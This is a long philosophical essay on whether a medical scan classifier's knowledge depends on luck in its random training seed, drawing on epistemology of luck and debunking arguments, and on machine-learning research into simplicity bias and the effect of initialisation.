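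Pritchard's condition concerns how a disposition fits with the knower's other dispositions now, so a disposition with an odd origin can meet it. For example, a person might gradually learn to use an implanted device the way she uses her eyes. In the lesion classifier, the response to lesions determines every answer, so there is no other disposition for it to conflict with. We could make the condition about acquisition by requiring that the knower earned the ability, but that would rule out knowledge gained through good eyesight, which nobody earns.

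### Vahid's stricter demand

The lesion classifier would fall more directly under Hamid Vahid's ban on what he calls justification-oriented luck. Because the ban covers luck in a person's evidence as well as in her abilities, it is stricter than Goldman's condition and denies knowledge to the bank teller. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's wording, a person has knowledge only if she could not easily have been unjustified in holding "that very belief".

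If Vahid takes "that very belief" literally, he gets the right verdict about the teller but loses the verdict he wants about Jill, the newspaper reader whose lack of knowledge he set out to explain. If the teller had kept her eyes down, she would not have believed that the robber was the president of the bank, so she was never close to believing it without justification. But if Jill had seen the false denial on television, she would not have known what to believe, so the condition doesn't rule out her knowledge either.

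The literal reading of Vahid's condition also has strange results in the hospital case, if we assume that relying on the mark is unjustified. For a marked scan with a lesion, all hundred classifiers output "disease", so the lesion classifier could easily have held that belief on a worse basis. The condition would then exclude knowledge even though every seed gives the right answer. For an unmarked scan with a lesion, eighty seeds lead to the output "no disease", which is a different belief, so the condition would allow knowledge even though most seeds give the wrong answer.

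Goldman's requirement doesn't have these problems. The teller got her eyesight from human development, which usually produces good eyes, and only her glance was lucky. So one can hold that acquisition matters without accepting Vahid's condition.

### What the pipeline must be reliable at

Goldman was writing about people, but his requirement applies quite naturally to machine learning. The training pipeline corresponds to the second-order process, and the trained classifiers are the methods it produces. To judge whether the pipeline is reliable, we have to look at more than the one classifier the hospital got. *Cognition and Epistemic Reliability* (Hatfield, 1986), a commentary on Goldman, compares the human learner to a general-purpose machine that can run many programs. On this approach, whatever selects our methods has to be shown to work across a wide range of circumstances. Testing a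 pipeline this way would mean varying the seed and perhaps also the hospital that supplies the data.

The test also applies to developers who train only once. Alston points out that an instrument can be unreliable even if someone uses it only once and it happens to give the right reading, because reliability depends on what would happen over a long and varied series of uses. Likewise, a pipeline may be an unreliable way to get a lesion classifier even if it returned one on its only run.

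How good the hospital's pipeline is depends on what we ask it to produce:

| What we measure | Original hospital | Clinics without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that are right at least 90% of the time | 100 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Correct answers from all the classifiers together | 95% | about 63% |

At the original hospital, the pipeline passes whether we count reliable classifiers or correct answers. At the clinics, it fails badly if we count reliable classifiers, but if we count correct answers, it passes the test that Rabinowitz adopts, because 63% is more than half. That test seems too lenient, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the threshold for justified belief should be well above half. But a higher threshold doesn't settle the matter, because the result depends on where the scans come from. If nine in ten come from the original hospital, the hundred classifiers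 together are right about 92% of the time, and even a mark classifier on its own is right 91% of the time.

Goldman's theory is about true and false beliefs, and features matter to it only because some keep leading to true beliefs where others stop. It therefore doesn't support the seemingly simpler requirement that the pipeline reliably produce models that use sound features. If the classifiers will be used only at the original hospital, where the mark is as good a guide as the lesion, Goldman's requirement gives no reason to deny knowledge to any of them. If they will be used only at clinics without marks, and we judge the pipeline by how many of its classifiers are reliable, his requirement denies full justification to all hundred, including the twenty that are right 94% of the time there.

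The requirement is at least easier to meet than a safety test that includes other seeds. One bad seed in a hundred would be enough to fail Pritchard's test, but the pipeline would still be reliable by any of these measures.

The hardest consequence of this view to accept is that one of two identical networks may have knowledge that the other lacks. Suppose that a second hospital uses the same pipeline but also erases the mark from some test images and discards every classifier whose answers change. It always ends up with a lesion classifier, so its whole procedure is a reliable second-order process. Suppose also that this classifier has exactly the same weights as the first hospital's lucky one. Both networks receive the same unmarked scan, process it in the same way and output "disease", yet on this view only the second one may know that the patient is ill. A supporter can rightly point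 out that the nurse would be better placed if she had learned the same rule from a good textbook, but she would then also have a good reason to trust the rule. The second hospital's staff have such a reason, but their network has no reason that the first network lacks.

### Evolution and schooling

The argument from ubiquity is also a problem for this view, since genetic mutations are random and the school a child attends may depend on where her parents found a flat.

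The usual reply is that chance only supplies the alternatives. Natural selection tends to keep eyes that show their owners where things are, and good schools correct their pupils' mistakes. Goldman requires a reliable second-order process, which can involve chance, and these processes qualify because they favour the truth. Training also favours the truth, since the optimiser rewards correct answers. At the hospital, however, it rewards them only on scans where the lesion and the mark always occur together, so it doesn't favour the classifiers that will still be right elsewhere.

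The reply works better for eyesight than for schooling. Hatfield observes that learning as such doesn't determine how much of what we learn is true. A society could teach its members concepts and beliefs that leave them ignorant, and what people learn is about as reliable as the culture that teaches them. We can expect wild animals to learn about their surroundings reasonably well, but Hatfield doubts that a similar biological argument works for humans, whose true beliefs about the atom could lead to their destruction.

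Suppose that four in five of a country's schools teach false chemistry, and that a lottery sends a girl to one of the others, where a competent teacher explains that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen. Surely she knows it afterwards. A defender of Goldman's requirement can say that the relevant second-order process is learning from this teacher, which is reliable, and that the lottery only brought her to the classroom. But we could equally say that the relevant process at the hospital is training from this particular seed, which returns a lesion classifier every time if nothing else changes. Without a principled way to choose between broad and narrow descriptions of the process, we can't use the requirement to decide which of the two, the girl or the classifier, has knowledge.

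Goldman's distinction between processes and methods offers a different defence. The child who escaped her family's disorder of colour vision was born with good eyes, so a requirement on acquired methods doesn't apply to her, whereas the classifier acquired its response to lesions in training. This defence needs a reason why luck in what we learn is worse than luck in what we inherit. For people there is a fairly good one. Rabinowitz traces failures to choose a suitable method to poor reasoning or poor use of memory, and the nurse did reason poorly, because she should have checked who had written the rules. The network made no such mistake, because it had no beliefs before training that it could have used to choose its features more carefully. If the nurse lacks knowledge because she was careless, then at the hospital it was the developers who were careless. That is a reason to doubt what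 they know about the classifier, but it doesn't give us a reason to doubt what the classifier knows about the patient.

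## The view that learning about the seed should lower confidence

Finding out about the seed may also matter, because some philosophers hold that we should be less confident in a belief once we learn that it has an arbitrary origin, even if the belief was knowledge until then. This is a kind of debunking argument, which uses the origin of a belief as a reason to doubt it. Debunking is "genealogical" when it appeals to things like upbringing, culture or evolution. Srinivasan's *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* gives an early example from the Greek philosopher Xenophanes, who observed that if horses could draw, they would draw gods that looked like horses. His observation does seem to weaken the Greeks' grounds for thinking that their gods look human, though it doesn't prove them wrong, since a belief with a silly origin can still be true.

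Someone can lose knowledge in this way without having made a mistake. In an example from *The Archimedean Urge* (Srinivasan 2015), Charlotte sees a red book on a laboratory table, and her chemistry teacher tells her that a red light is making things on the table look red. The teacher is wrong, and there is no red light. Charlotte saw the book correctly, but many epistemologists would say that she is no longer justified in believing that it is red, because she has every reason to trust her teacher. They call this loss of justification defeat. At a clinic without marks, a doctor who learns that eighty of the hundred seeds led to a mark classifier may be in Charlotte's position, even if her own classifier relies on the lesion.

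### The coin-tossing scholar

Adam Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, imagines a scholar who tosses a coin to choose between Harvard and Oxford. The coin sends him to Oxford, where he comes to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction between sentences that are true by their meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and sentences whose truth also depends on the world. He later learns that at Harvard he would have rejected the distinction on the same evidence. The case comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard in 1961 and was disturbed by how closely philosophers' views on the distinction matched their graduate schools. The scholar might conclude either that Oxford biased him or that it helped him see the truth and he was lucky not to go to Harvard.

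Elga thinks the right reaction depends on whether the coin toss put the scholar at risk of violating his own standards for good reasoning. In one version of the story, both schools teach the same standards, but their students break them by trusting the local experts too much. The scholar then has reason to think he accepted arguments that he himself would consider bad, so he should become less confident.

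Elga compares him to a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, and then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that can ruin people's reasoning while leaving them sure that they are reasoning well. The pilot should doubt her calculation even if she did it perfectly, because it might well seem right to her even with hypoxia.

In the other version, the two schools teach different standards, and the students at each apply them without error. The coin toss determined which standards the scholar has, but it gives him no reason to think that he has misapplied them. Elga claims that he needn't become less confident, and expects readers to find this hard to accept.

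Elga traces their discomfort to an argument he calls "chance of error". At most one of the two schools' positions is justified, so the scholar had at least a 50% chance of ending up with an unjustified one. The scholar has no independent reason to think that he was lucky, so it would be unreasonable for him to be confident that he was. Elga compares this argument, without trying to refute it, to a general argument for scepticism. Some sets of beliefs are coherent and seem fine to the people who hold them but are still unjustified. I have no independent reason to think that my own beliefs aren't like that, so I can't reasonably be confident that they aren't. Both arguments rely on the step from having no independent reason to having no good reason at all. If we can block that step in the general argument, we can block it in the scholar's case too, and if we can't, the sceptical problem arises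 with or without the coin toss. On Elga's view, learning about the toss makes the general sceptical worry more vivid but doesn't strengthen it.

### Possible error and probable error

The 50% figure gets little attention in this comparison, but Vavova (2016) argues in *Irrelevant Influences* that such a figure is crucial. Suppose a friend remarks that you might be a brain in a vat, kept alive and fed artificial experiences. You can dismiss this. But suppose she then says that she tossed a coin yesterday to decide whether to put your brain in a vat, and won't tell you how it landed. You now have evidence that error is probable, not just possible.

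Vavova's main example is an experiment on pet therapy for elderly patients. A woman reads the data and becomes convinced that the therapy works. The experimenters then tell her that they used subliminal images to push half the participants towards one reading of the data, and that they can't say which half she was in. She can't reasonably answer, "The therapy works, and I believe it works, so luckily I wasn't in that half." An experimenter could reasonably give a similar answer about herself, because she has no evidence that anyone tampered with her.

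Vavova concludes from such cases that you should revise your confidence in a belief, as far as you can, to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief in question or on the arguments that led you to it. She contrasts this with a more demanding principle, on which you must revise whenever you lack independent reason to think that you are *not* mistaken. Nobody could meet that demand, because nobody has independent evidence against being a brain in a vat. Elga's comparison with scepticism is a good objection to the demanding principle, but not to Vavova's own, which applies only when there is positive evidence of error.

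Her principle doesn't always require people to lower their confidence in a belief that depends on where they happened to study. If Cohen thought Harvard and Oxford were equally good places to learn philosophy, the match between school and opinion would give him reason to think that the error could be his. But if he knew that Harvard's teachers were much more charismatic, and so more likely to sway their students for bad reasons, he could keep his view, because he would have a reason to trust Oxford that doesn't depend on the analytic/synthetic distinction.

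Roger White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, is more doubtful that origins matter in themselves. He starts from the difference between a belief's causes and its grounds. He believes his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen, and this memory both helps cause the belief and gives a reason for it. A coin toss can cause a belief without giving a reason for it. According to Vavova, White thinks learning of such a cause is worrying only when it reveals something else worrying, such as disagreement. On this view, the scholar should be troubled that able philosophers at Harvard reject the distinction he accepts, but how he came to accept it gives him no further reason to worry.

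Vavova replies that a bias could affect everyone. If a dictator had brainwashed the whole population, the lack of dissent would not reassure someone who found out. Similarly, if all hundred seeds had led to mark classifiers, the classifiers would never disagree about a scan, but a doctor at a clinic without marks who learned this would have even more reason to doubt her classifier. So she should worry about the probability of error, and disagreement matters because it is sometimes evidence of error.

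### Accidental reliability

In *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation*, a reply to Elga, Schechter argues that someone can follow her standards perfectly and still have to lower her confidence when she learns where those standards came from, because the standards themselves may require it. He thinks ours often do. We prefer theories that explain striking facts to theories that treat them as accidents, and it is a striking fact that our reasoning about some subject is reliable. Suppose I learn that if I am reliable about a subject, this can only be an accident. Then I am under pressure to deny that it is an accident, deny that it is striking, or doubt that I am reliable. Usually I should become somewhat less confident that I am reliable, and so less confident in my beliefs about the subject.

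To show that this isn't just scepticism again, Schechter asks us to imagine believing that there are many coherent sets of standards, only one of them correct, and that God gave us ours. The thought is much more unsettling if God picked our set by tossing coins than if God gave us the correct one out of benevolence. Yet we have no independent reason in either story to think that our standards are correct, so Elga's diagnosis can't explain the difference. Schechter's answer is that only the benevolent story explains why we have the correct standards. But the coin tosses also make it very unlikely that we have them, so Vavova could explain the difference just as well by the chance of error.

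The contrast applies to the two hospitals with identical networks, where only the second hospital had screened out classifiers that relied on the mark. Even if both networks contain the same knowledge, a doctor who knows how each hospital chose its network should trust the second one more, because she can explain why it would work elsewhere. Training itself might also provide an explanation, if its bias towards simple functions happened to favour sound features.

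Schechter also points out that Elga's view would undermine other arguments, including a well-known one by Paul Benacerraf and Hartry Field against Platonism in the philosophy of mathematics. Platonists think that numbers exist outside space and time and have no effects on anything. Benacerraf and Field argue that this makes it hard to explain why mathematicians are reliable about numbers. On Elga's view, a Platonist can reply that mathematicians are lucky. Many philosophers find the argument compelling, and Schechter thinks we would need a very good reason to dismiss it so easily.

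### Srinivasan's five arguments

Srinivasan (2015) examines what a general case for genealogical doubt would need. She imagines two groups, "Westerners" and "Easterners", whose upbringings lead them to opposite answers to every philosophical question, and sets out five arguments a sceptic might use against the Westerners.

The argument from insensitivity is that the Westerners' upbringing would have given them the same judgments even if those judgments had been false. If we know something only when we wouldn't have believed it had it been false, then the Westerners don't know what they think they know. But a brain in a vat would still believe that it wasn't one, so by the same test none of us knows that we aren't brains in vats. And if we know whatever we can see follows from what we know, then we don't even know that we have hands, since having hands implies not being a brain in a vat.

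The argument from explanatory inertness is that we can fully explain the Westerners' judgments without mentioning whether they are true, so the judgments are unjustified. Some philosophers reply that the facts help cause the judgments. For example, if goodness just is whatever promotes human welfare, it can affect what people believe. The argument from coincidence is that we need an explanation of how the judgments could reliably match the truth, given where they came from. One reply is that explanations have to stop somewhere, and that it is also a kind of good luck that we aren't brains in vats.

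The argument from probability is that, given only its origin, each judgment is no more than 50% likely to be true. But we usually have other evidence. If Mary tells the truth half the time and says that Liz is in Hawaii, her word alone makes it 50% likely that Liz is there, but it is much less likely if I have just seen Liz in Oxford. The sceptic will answer that, in philosophy, the only other evidence is how things seem to us. Srinivasan thinks that restricting the evidence in this way is very close to what a general sceptic does.

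Srinivasan finds the argument from unreliability the most promising, because it uses the safety condition. The origin of the Westerners' judgments is strong evidence that the same method could easily have led them to the opposite answers, so they should give the judgments up. But this argument assumes that Westerners and Easterners use the same method. A Westerner will say that her method is different and better, and Srinivasan sees no neutral way to settle the matter. Some epistemologists also reject defeat. On one such view, Charlotte may dismiss her teacher's warning as misleading because the book is in fact red. On another, she may keep believing that it is red while also believing that this belief is unjustified.

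For the scan classifiers, the arguments from insensitivity and inertness have little to do with the seed. The disease causes the lesion, which causes a lesion classifier to output "disease", so the disease helps explain the output. If the patient had been healthy, there would usually have been no lesion and the output would have been different. At a clinic without marks, a mark classifier outputs "no disease" whether or not the patient is ill, so its correct answers there are insensitive to the patient's health and not explained by it, whatever the seed. The seed does matter to the other three arguments, and for those a doctor has a count of how many runs went wrong, which Srinivasan's sceptic lacks.

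### Self-defeat and genealogical luck

Each of the five arguments relies on a disputed claim about knowledge, evidence or explanation. Epistemologists' opinions on these claims also vary with their training. Srinivasan remarks that someone's view on one of them probably depends a good deal on whether they studied at Oxford in the early 21st century. So if the sceptic is right about philosophical judgments, he has no reason to accept his own premises. His conclusion could still be true, and if we accept the premises ourselves, our own views about knowledge may be unstable.

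The charge of self-defeat gives little reason to keep trusting a classifier. A doctor can doubt the classifier because eighty of the hundred runs went wrong without doubting philosophical judgment in general, and the seed had no influence on her ability to count. She does need a principle linking evidence of error to confidence, and philosophers can dispute any such principle. But Vavova's is modest, and someone who rejected it altogether would have to say that the pilot can ignore her altitude.

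One way to resist genealogical doubt is to accept that people can know things because they were lucky in their origins. Srinivasan explores this response in the 2015 paper without endorsing it. A Westerner could then regard Easterners much as she regards brains in vats, as unlucky people whose errors don't threaten what she knows. Srinivasan calls such luck in one's origins "genealogical luck", and in the later paper she says she takes herself to know that she has it with respect to her feminist beliefs. Her least controversial example contrasts us with William Paley, who thought that nature showed signs of intelligent design and died four years before Charles Darwin was born. We are lucky to have been born after Darwin, and it isn't odd to say so.

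Claiming such luck is more uncomfortable in religion or morality, where the other side might see all our evidence and still disagree. Srinivasan thinks part of the discomfort is moral. It seems unfair that some people's birth should shut them out of knowledge, and arrogant to claim not to be one of them. But being well placed to know something doesn't make a person praiseworthy, just as a brain in a vat isn't to blame for its ignorance.

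Vavova also offers a case against always demanding independent reasons. Suppose your friend Robert, whose judgment you have always found as good as your own, thinks that homosexuality is immoral, and no argument changes his mind. It seems right to conclude that his judgment on this question is impaired, although your only reason for thinking so is that homosexuality is not immoral. This is a difficulty for her principle, which would require you to set that conviction aside. The objection is strongest for convictions that we hold more firmly than any opinion about who is reliable, and we don't hold the diagnosis of a single scan that firmly.

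The scan classifiers are also closer to Paley's case than to Robert's. Paley would probably have changed his mind if he had read Darwin, and the hospital can find out which classifiers are right by following up the patients. A doctor therefore doesn't need to insist that she was lucky with the seed when she or the developers could look for evidence.

### Whether a user should treat the output as an appearance

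Elga thinks there is a limit to when you can say "I was lucky". Suppose you learn that someone tossed a coin while you slept last night, and that if it landed tails, your brain is now in a vat, receiving just the experiences you would have had anyway. You should be seriously unsure whether you are a brain in a vat, and it would be feeble to reply that, luckily, the coin landed heads. Elga explains this by distinguishing appearances from all-things-considered judgments, the conclusions we reach after weighing everything we know. We can always correct for the way things look, as we do when we put on tinted glasses or read the warning on a car's side mirror.

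He thinks we can sometimes reasonably stand by an all-things-considered judgment while thinking that a coin toss determined how we would make it. Otherwise, nobody could reasonably learn that a coin toss had determined how they make their judgments. In his example, the parents of twin babies, Jill and Jack, tossed a coin to decide which twin would get a drug that made arguments for God seem more persuasive and which would get one with the opposite effect. Jill now believes in God. If her parents showed her the drugs, the video and an old newspaper report, it would be absurd for her to keep denying that the toss influenced how she judges those arguments. After taking all this into account, she will still have some opinion about God, and she should think that it is partly the result of the toss.

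Skipper's *Can Arbitrary Beliefs be Rational?* (2022) shows that three attractive claims cannot all be true: that some arbitrary beliefs are rational, that rationality requires a certain trust in one's own way of judging, and that rationality forbids crediting oneself with certain kinds of luck. Elga in effect gives up the third claim.

For a doctor, a classifier's output is much more like an appearance than a judgment of her own. She can set it aside while she decides whether to trust it, as she would a thermometer reading, and Elga's argument about Jill does not justify standing by it. So even on his view, which is unusually permissive about arbitrary origins, she should discount the output if she has evidence that it may mislead.

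How much she should discount it depends on where she works and what the output is. At the original hospital, every seed gives an equally accurate classifier, so learning about the seed gives her no reason to change her confidence. At a clinic without marks, about 55% of the patients are healthy, by the earlier figures. Suppose for simplicity that mark classifiers always output "no disease" there, and that lesion classifiers are right about 94% of ill patients and 94% of healthy ones. If 1,000 scans each go to a classifier drawn at random from the hundred, about 200 will go to lesion classifiers and 800 to mark classifiers. The output will be "disease" for about 91 patients, of whom 85 are ill, and "no disease" for the other 909, of whom only 543 are healthy.

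| Output at a clinic without marks | Chance it is right if the doctor knows she has a lesion classifier | Chance it is right if she doesn't know the seed's effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Disease" | 93% | 93% |
| "No disease" | 95% | 60% |

The doctor needn't discount "disease", because only a lesion classifier ever gives that output, so the output is also evidence that the seed was a good one. But she learns little more from "no disease" than she already knew from the proportion of healthy patients. If she trusted every output to the average degree, 63%, she would be far too doubtful of "disease" and slightly too confident of "no disease". In chancy envatting, by contrast, the experiences are the same however the coin landed. The doctor is also better off than the man who picked a thermometer from Goldman's basket, as long as she knows how the bad classifiers err.

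If she knows only that the developers typed 42 and might have typed something else, she is more like someone whose friend remarks that we could all be brains in vats. She has learned that another network was possible, but not that hers is probably bad. Unlike that person, however, she has some reason for doubt, because D'Amour and colleagues found that changing the seed can alter how a model behaves on unfamiliar data. Without results from other runs, she can't tell how strong that reason is.

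### A model that learns about its own seed

A scan classifier takes only images as input, so nobody can tell it about its seed. If it knows that a patient is ill, learning about the seed can't defeat its knowledge, although it may well defeat the doctor's. We can ask how a model should respond only if we imagine a network that reads both scans and text and can reconsider its answers. Suppose that this network relies on the lesion, and that its developers tell it that it came from seed 17 and that eighty of the hundred seeds produced networks that rely on the mark.

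The seed number, 17, is not useful to the model by itself. If the developers' records showed that this seed led to a network that relies on the lesion, that should raise the model's confidence. Without such records, the model has the same figures as the doctor.

Both versions of Elga's story about the scholar have a counterpart here. If all hundred networks would agree, when asked, that a printed mark in the corner is a bad reason to diagnose a disease, but eighty of the others rely on it anyway, then our network is like the pilot and should doubt its reading of the scan even if the reading was perfect. But if the seed also determines what a network counts as a good reason, so that those eighty would defend the mark after any amount of reflection, Elga would let our network stand by its judgment.

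This permission applies only to a judgment that already takes the news into account. The network isn't entitled to ignore the figures just because it made the reading itself. Like the doctor, it can treat its first reading of the scan as an appearance and do the same arithmetic. If it has just output "no disease" at a clinic without marks, it should be much less confident in that answer after the arithmetic than before. Elga accepts that Jill's opinion about God may change in this way when she learns about the treatment.

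The network differs from the doctor in that the seed that influenced how it reads scans also influenced the weights it uses to think about seeds. If it distrusted everything the seed had influenced, it would have to distrust its reasons for doing so, and it would face the same threat of self-defeat as Srinivasan's sceptic. Vavova considers a similar case, in which everything Cohen believes rests on his belief in the analytic/synthetic distinction. To assess that belief independently, he would have to set aside all his other beliefs, which would leave him no basis for concluding that he was probably wrong. Her principle therefore doesn't tell him to revise. Schechter leaves open whether anyone can rationally distrust their own most fundamental rules of reasoning.

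So the network should lower its confidence in its reading of a scan when it has figures on how often such readings are wrong, but the mere fact that a seed shaped all its reasoning gives it nothing definite to correct. The doctor can go further, because even if she trusts none of the network's outputs, including those about its own reliability, she can check its answers against her own reading of the scans and what later happened to the patients.

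## The view that training selects systematically and not by luck

The doctor's figures came from an invented hospital, where eighty of a hundred seeds led to a classifier that relies on the mark. If real training seldom splits the seeds like this, luck plays a much smaller part. Research on why neural networks do well on new data gives one reason to think that such splits are rare. Several groups have found that networks strongly favour simple functions, a tendency they call simplicity bias, so most training runs end with one of the simpler functions that fit the data. None of these researchers was writing about knowledge, but if they are right, a model may rely on sound features because of a stable tendency of its training pipeline and not because of its seed.

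### Why random weights give simple functions

Networks usually have far more weights than training examples. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, recall an experiment in which other researchers trained networks on a standard collection of images with random labels. The networks learned these labels almost as quickly as the real ones. So a network can fit its training data just by memorising it, and it will then do no better than chance on new data. The puzzle is why networks trained on real labels do so much better on new data.

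Valle Pérez and colleagues start from what they call the parameter-function map, which takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. Many settings give the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer along with their connections changes the weights but not the function. If we choose the weights at random, the probability of a function is the share of settings that produce it, and this share may be much larger for some functions than for others.

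A result from algorithmic information theory limits how probable a complicated function can be:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

K(f) is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Nobody can calculate the exact length in general, so researchers estimate it, for example from how small a compression algorithm can make a list of the function's outputs. The constants a and b depend on the map but not on the function.

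If a is 1, ten more bits of complexity lower a function's maximum probability by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If a is 0.5, the factor is only 32. A simple function could still be rare, because the formula gives only a maximum. But the functions that turn up in random sampling usually have probabilities fairly close to the maximum on a logarithmic scale.

Valle Pérez and colleagues point out that this argument describes the form a bias would take but doesn't prove that any map is biased. So they tested a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They sampled up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. All the common functions were simple. The rth most common function had a probability close to 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸), and by extrapolation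 the probabilities of the most and least likely functions differ by about 39 orders of magnitude.

On this formula, the thousand most common functions together have about 8% of the probability. If all functions were equally likely, they would have less than one part in 10³⁵. The other 92% is spread over the many less common functions, and it takes training data to rule them out. Suppose the right function is the thousandth most common, with a probability of about 1 in 89,000, and we keep only networks that give the right answers on 30 inputs. An unrelated function has about a one-in-a-billion chance of matching all 30 answers, so all the unrelated functions together keep less than a billionth of the original probability. The right function is then over ten thousand times more likely than all of them combined. The main remaining alternatives will be functions that closely resemble it.

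This works only if the right function is fairly simple. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained their network on complex functions, it did badly on new inputs. They think networks succeed in practice because real problems tend to be highly structured.

### A million training runs

Developers train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the batch-by-batch adjustment of weights described earlier, or a variant of it, rather than by choosing weights at random until something fits. Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that SGD samples roughly evenly from the weight settings that fit the data. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested whether trained networks behave as if their weights had been sampled this way.

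For random sampling, the probability of a function that fits the training set S is

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S),

where P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that fit. Mingard and colleagues compared this with how often SGD arrives at the same function. In their main experiment, a network learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits using 10,000 images. They trained it a million times from different random weights, stopping each run once it got every training image right, and recorded its answers on 100 test images. Two networks counted as computing the same function if they gave the same 100 answers. Random sampling would have taken far too long, so they approximated it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches random networks exactly only if their layers are infinitely wide.

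There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images as odd or even, but the same few tens of them made up 90% of the probability under both methods. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the approximation to random sampling. The two methods also agreed fairly well for other kinds of network, several variants of SGD, and tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. Mingard and colleagues conclude that networks generalise mainly because of a bias that exists before training, and that the choice of optimiser makes a smaller difference.

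Nine runs in ten produced one of a few tens of results, but the test images came from the same source as the training images, so this doesn't rule out that the seed affects which feature a classifier relies on. On scans from the invented hospital, all hundred classifiers would count as computing the same function, whichever feature they rely on.

In the hospital example, P(S) is the same for every function that fits the training data, so the data doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of two such functions. If no scan separates the lesion from the mark, that ratio depends entirely on the bias from before training. If the limit is exact, with a equal to 1, and there is just one function for each feature, a split of eighty to twenty means that the mark function is only two bits simpler. If it were ten bits simpler, only about one run in a thousand would produce a lesion classifier.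 So on this view, the seed determines which feature the model uses only when the rival features are almost equally simple.

### Guess and check

*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tested random sampling itself. Its "guess-and-check" method draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, and repeats this until the network gets all the training examples right. The method can find good solutions more often than bad ones only if good solutions are more common.

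Guess and check is extremely slow. A random guess at 32 yes-or-no labels is right about once in four billion tries, so Chiang and colleagues used only 2 to 32 training images, from two classes at a time, and tested the networks on 10,000. The network had over 10,000 weights, and some settings of those weights got every training image right and every test image wrong, so bad solutions existed. But the networks that guess and check found did about as well on new images as the ones SGD found. Chiang and colleagues propose the "volume hypothesis", that good solutions take up much more of the space of weights than bad ones. They also tried a method that changes one weight at a time without calculating gradients, which let them use more training images, and the results were similar. They acknowledge that this second experiment doesn't directly support the volume hypothesis.

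Chiang and colleagues compared SGD with guess and check only on networks that had a similar loss after adjusting for the size of their weights. They say SGD would otherwise have done much better, because guess and check mostly finds networks with a higher loss.

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) argue that even this comparison was unfair to SGD, because Chiang and colleagues had also drawn SGD's starting weights from between −1 and 1, a much wider range than usual. With such large weights, the loss becomes tiny as soon as the network gets every training image right, so SGD almost stops changing the weights. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the large starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% on new images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess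 and check stayed about the same. Running SGD on networks that guess and check had already found improved nearly all of them.

Peleg and Hein also varied the width and depth of the networks. Extra width helped SGD but not guess and check, so they attribute that benefit to SGD. Extra depth hurt guess and check and either hurt SGD or made no difference to it, so they attribute that effect to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, since their training sets were tiny.

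Both sides seem to be partly right. Chance on this task is 50%, so guess and check gained about 33 points over chance and SGD gained about 46. Guess and check therefore achieved roughly seven-tenths of SGD's gain, at least on this easy problem. SGD's extra 13 points are still enough to separate a good classifier from a mediocre one.

Which side is right matters less for the question about luck, because the architecture and the optimiser both belong to the training pipeline and neither changes when developers change only the seed. If either one strongly favours certain functions, the result is systematic. Guess and check illustrates this, because it picks networks at random, yet most of those that fit the training data perform fairly well. Such a method could satisfy Goldman's requirement, but not a safety test that covers every other network it could have selected.

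### A proof and a study of forgetting

The side that emphasises architecture gained a theoretical result in October 2026. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a network of width W and depth D whose weights someone draws uniformly at random from all the settings, within fixed limits, that fit n training examples. They prove that if a smaller network, of width w and depth d, can explain the data, then with high probability the large network's error on new data is at most of the order of

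wdWD / n,

leaving out logarithmic factors and some constants. The idea is that we can build the small network into the large one in an enormous number of ways, and can vary the weights slightly each time without spoiling the result. Settings that generalise well therefore greatly outnumber the others that fit the data. For example, a network 1,000 neurons wide and 10 layers deep has about ten million weights. If a network 10 wide and 3 deep explains the data, wdWD is only 300,000. Madhow and Wang also prove a version for data with some wrong labels, which the network has to fit along with the right ones.

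The theorem concerns a method that nobody could run on a large network. Madhow and Wang call it the "dumbest possible" learning rule, and chose it to find out how much the optimiser needs to contribute. But the theorem is again about error on further data from the same source. In the hospital example, a small network that detects the mark fits the data just as well as one that detects the lesion, so the error in the theorem is low whichever of them the large network resembles.

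In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (May 2026), Das, Beneventano and colleagues tested whether a bias that exists before training remains afterwards. They trained networks to classify small photographs, varying the scale of the random starting weights from 0.1 to 2.5. They averaged the accuracy on test images over ten seeds at each scale, then subtracted the lowest average from the highest. A large difference means that the final network still depends on its starting scale, which they call initialisation memory.

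| Training method (batches of 128 images) | Highest minus lowest average accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD with small steps | 26.5 points |
| Adam | 4.3 points |
| AdamW | 4.7 points |
| Muon | 4.0 points |
| Well-tuned standard SGD | 0.0 points |

With small SGD steps, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest starting scale to 58.6% at the largest, although every version got over 99.5% of the training images right. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 barely changed these accuracies. The standard recipe, which takes larger steps and shrinks the weights slightly at each one, reached 94.2% at every starting scale.

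Das and colleagues illustrate the reason with a toy network that multiplies its input by two weights, a and b. If training follows the slope of the loss in infinitely small steps, a² − b² never changes, so the final weights always depend on the starting ones. Shrinking both weights slightly during training makes this difference decay toward zero. The influence of the starting weights therefore depends on the total amount of shrinking, or of some similar effect, over training and not on how long training lasts.

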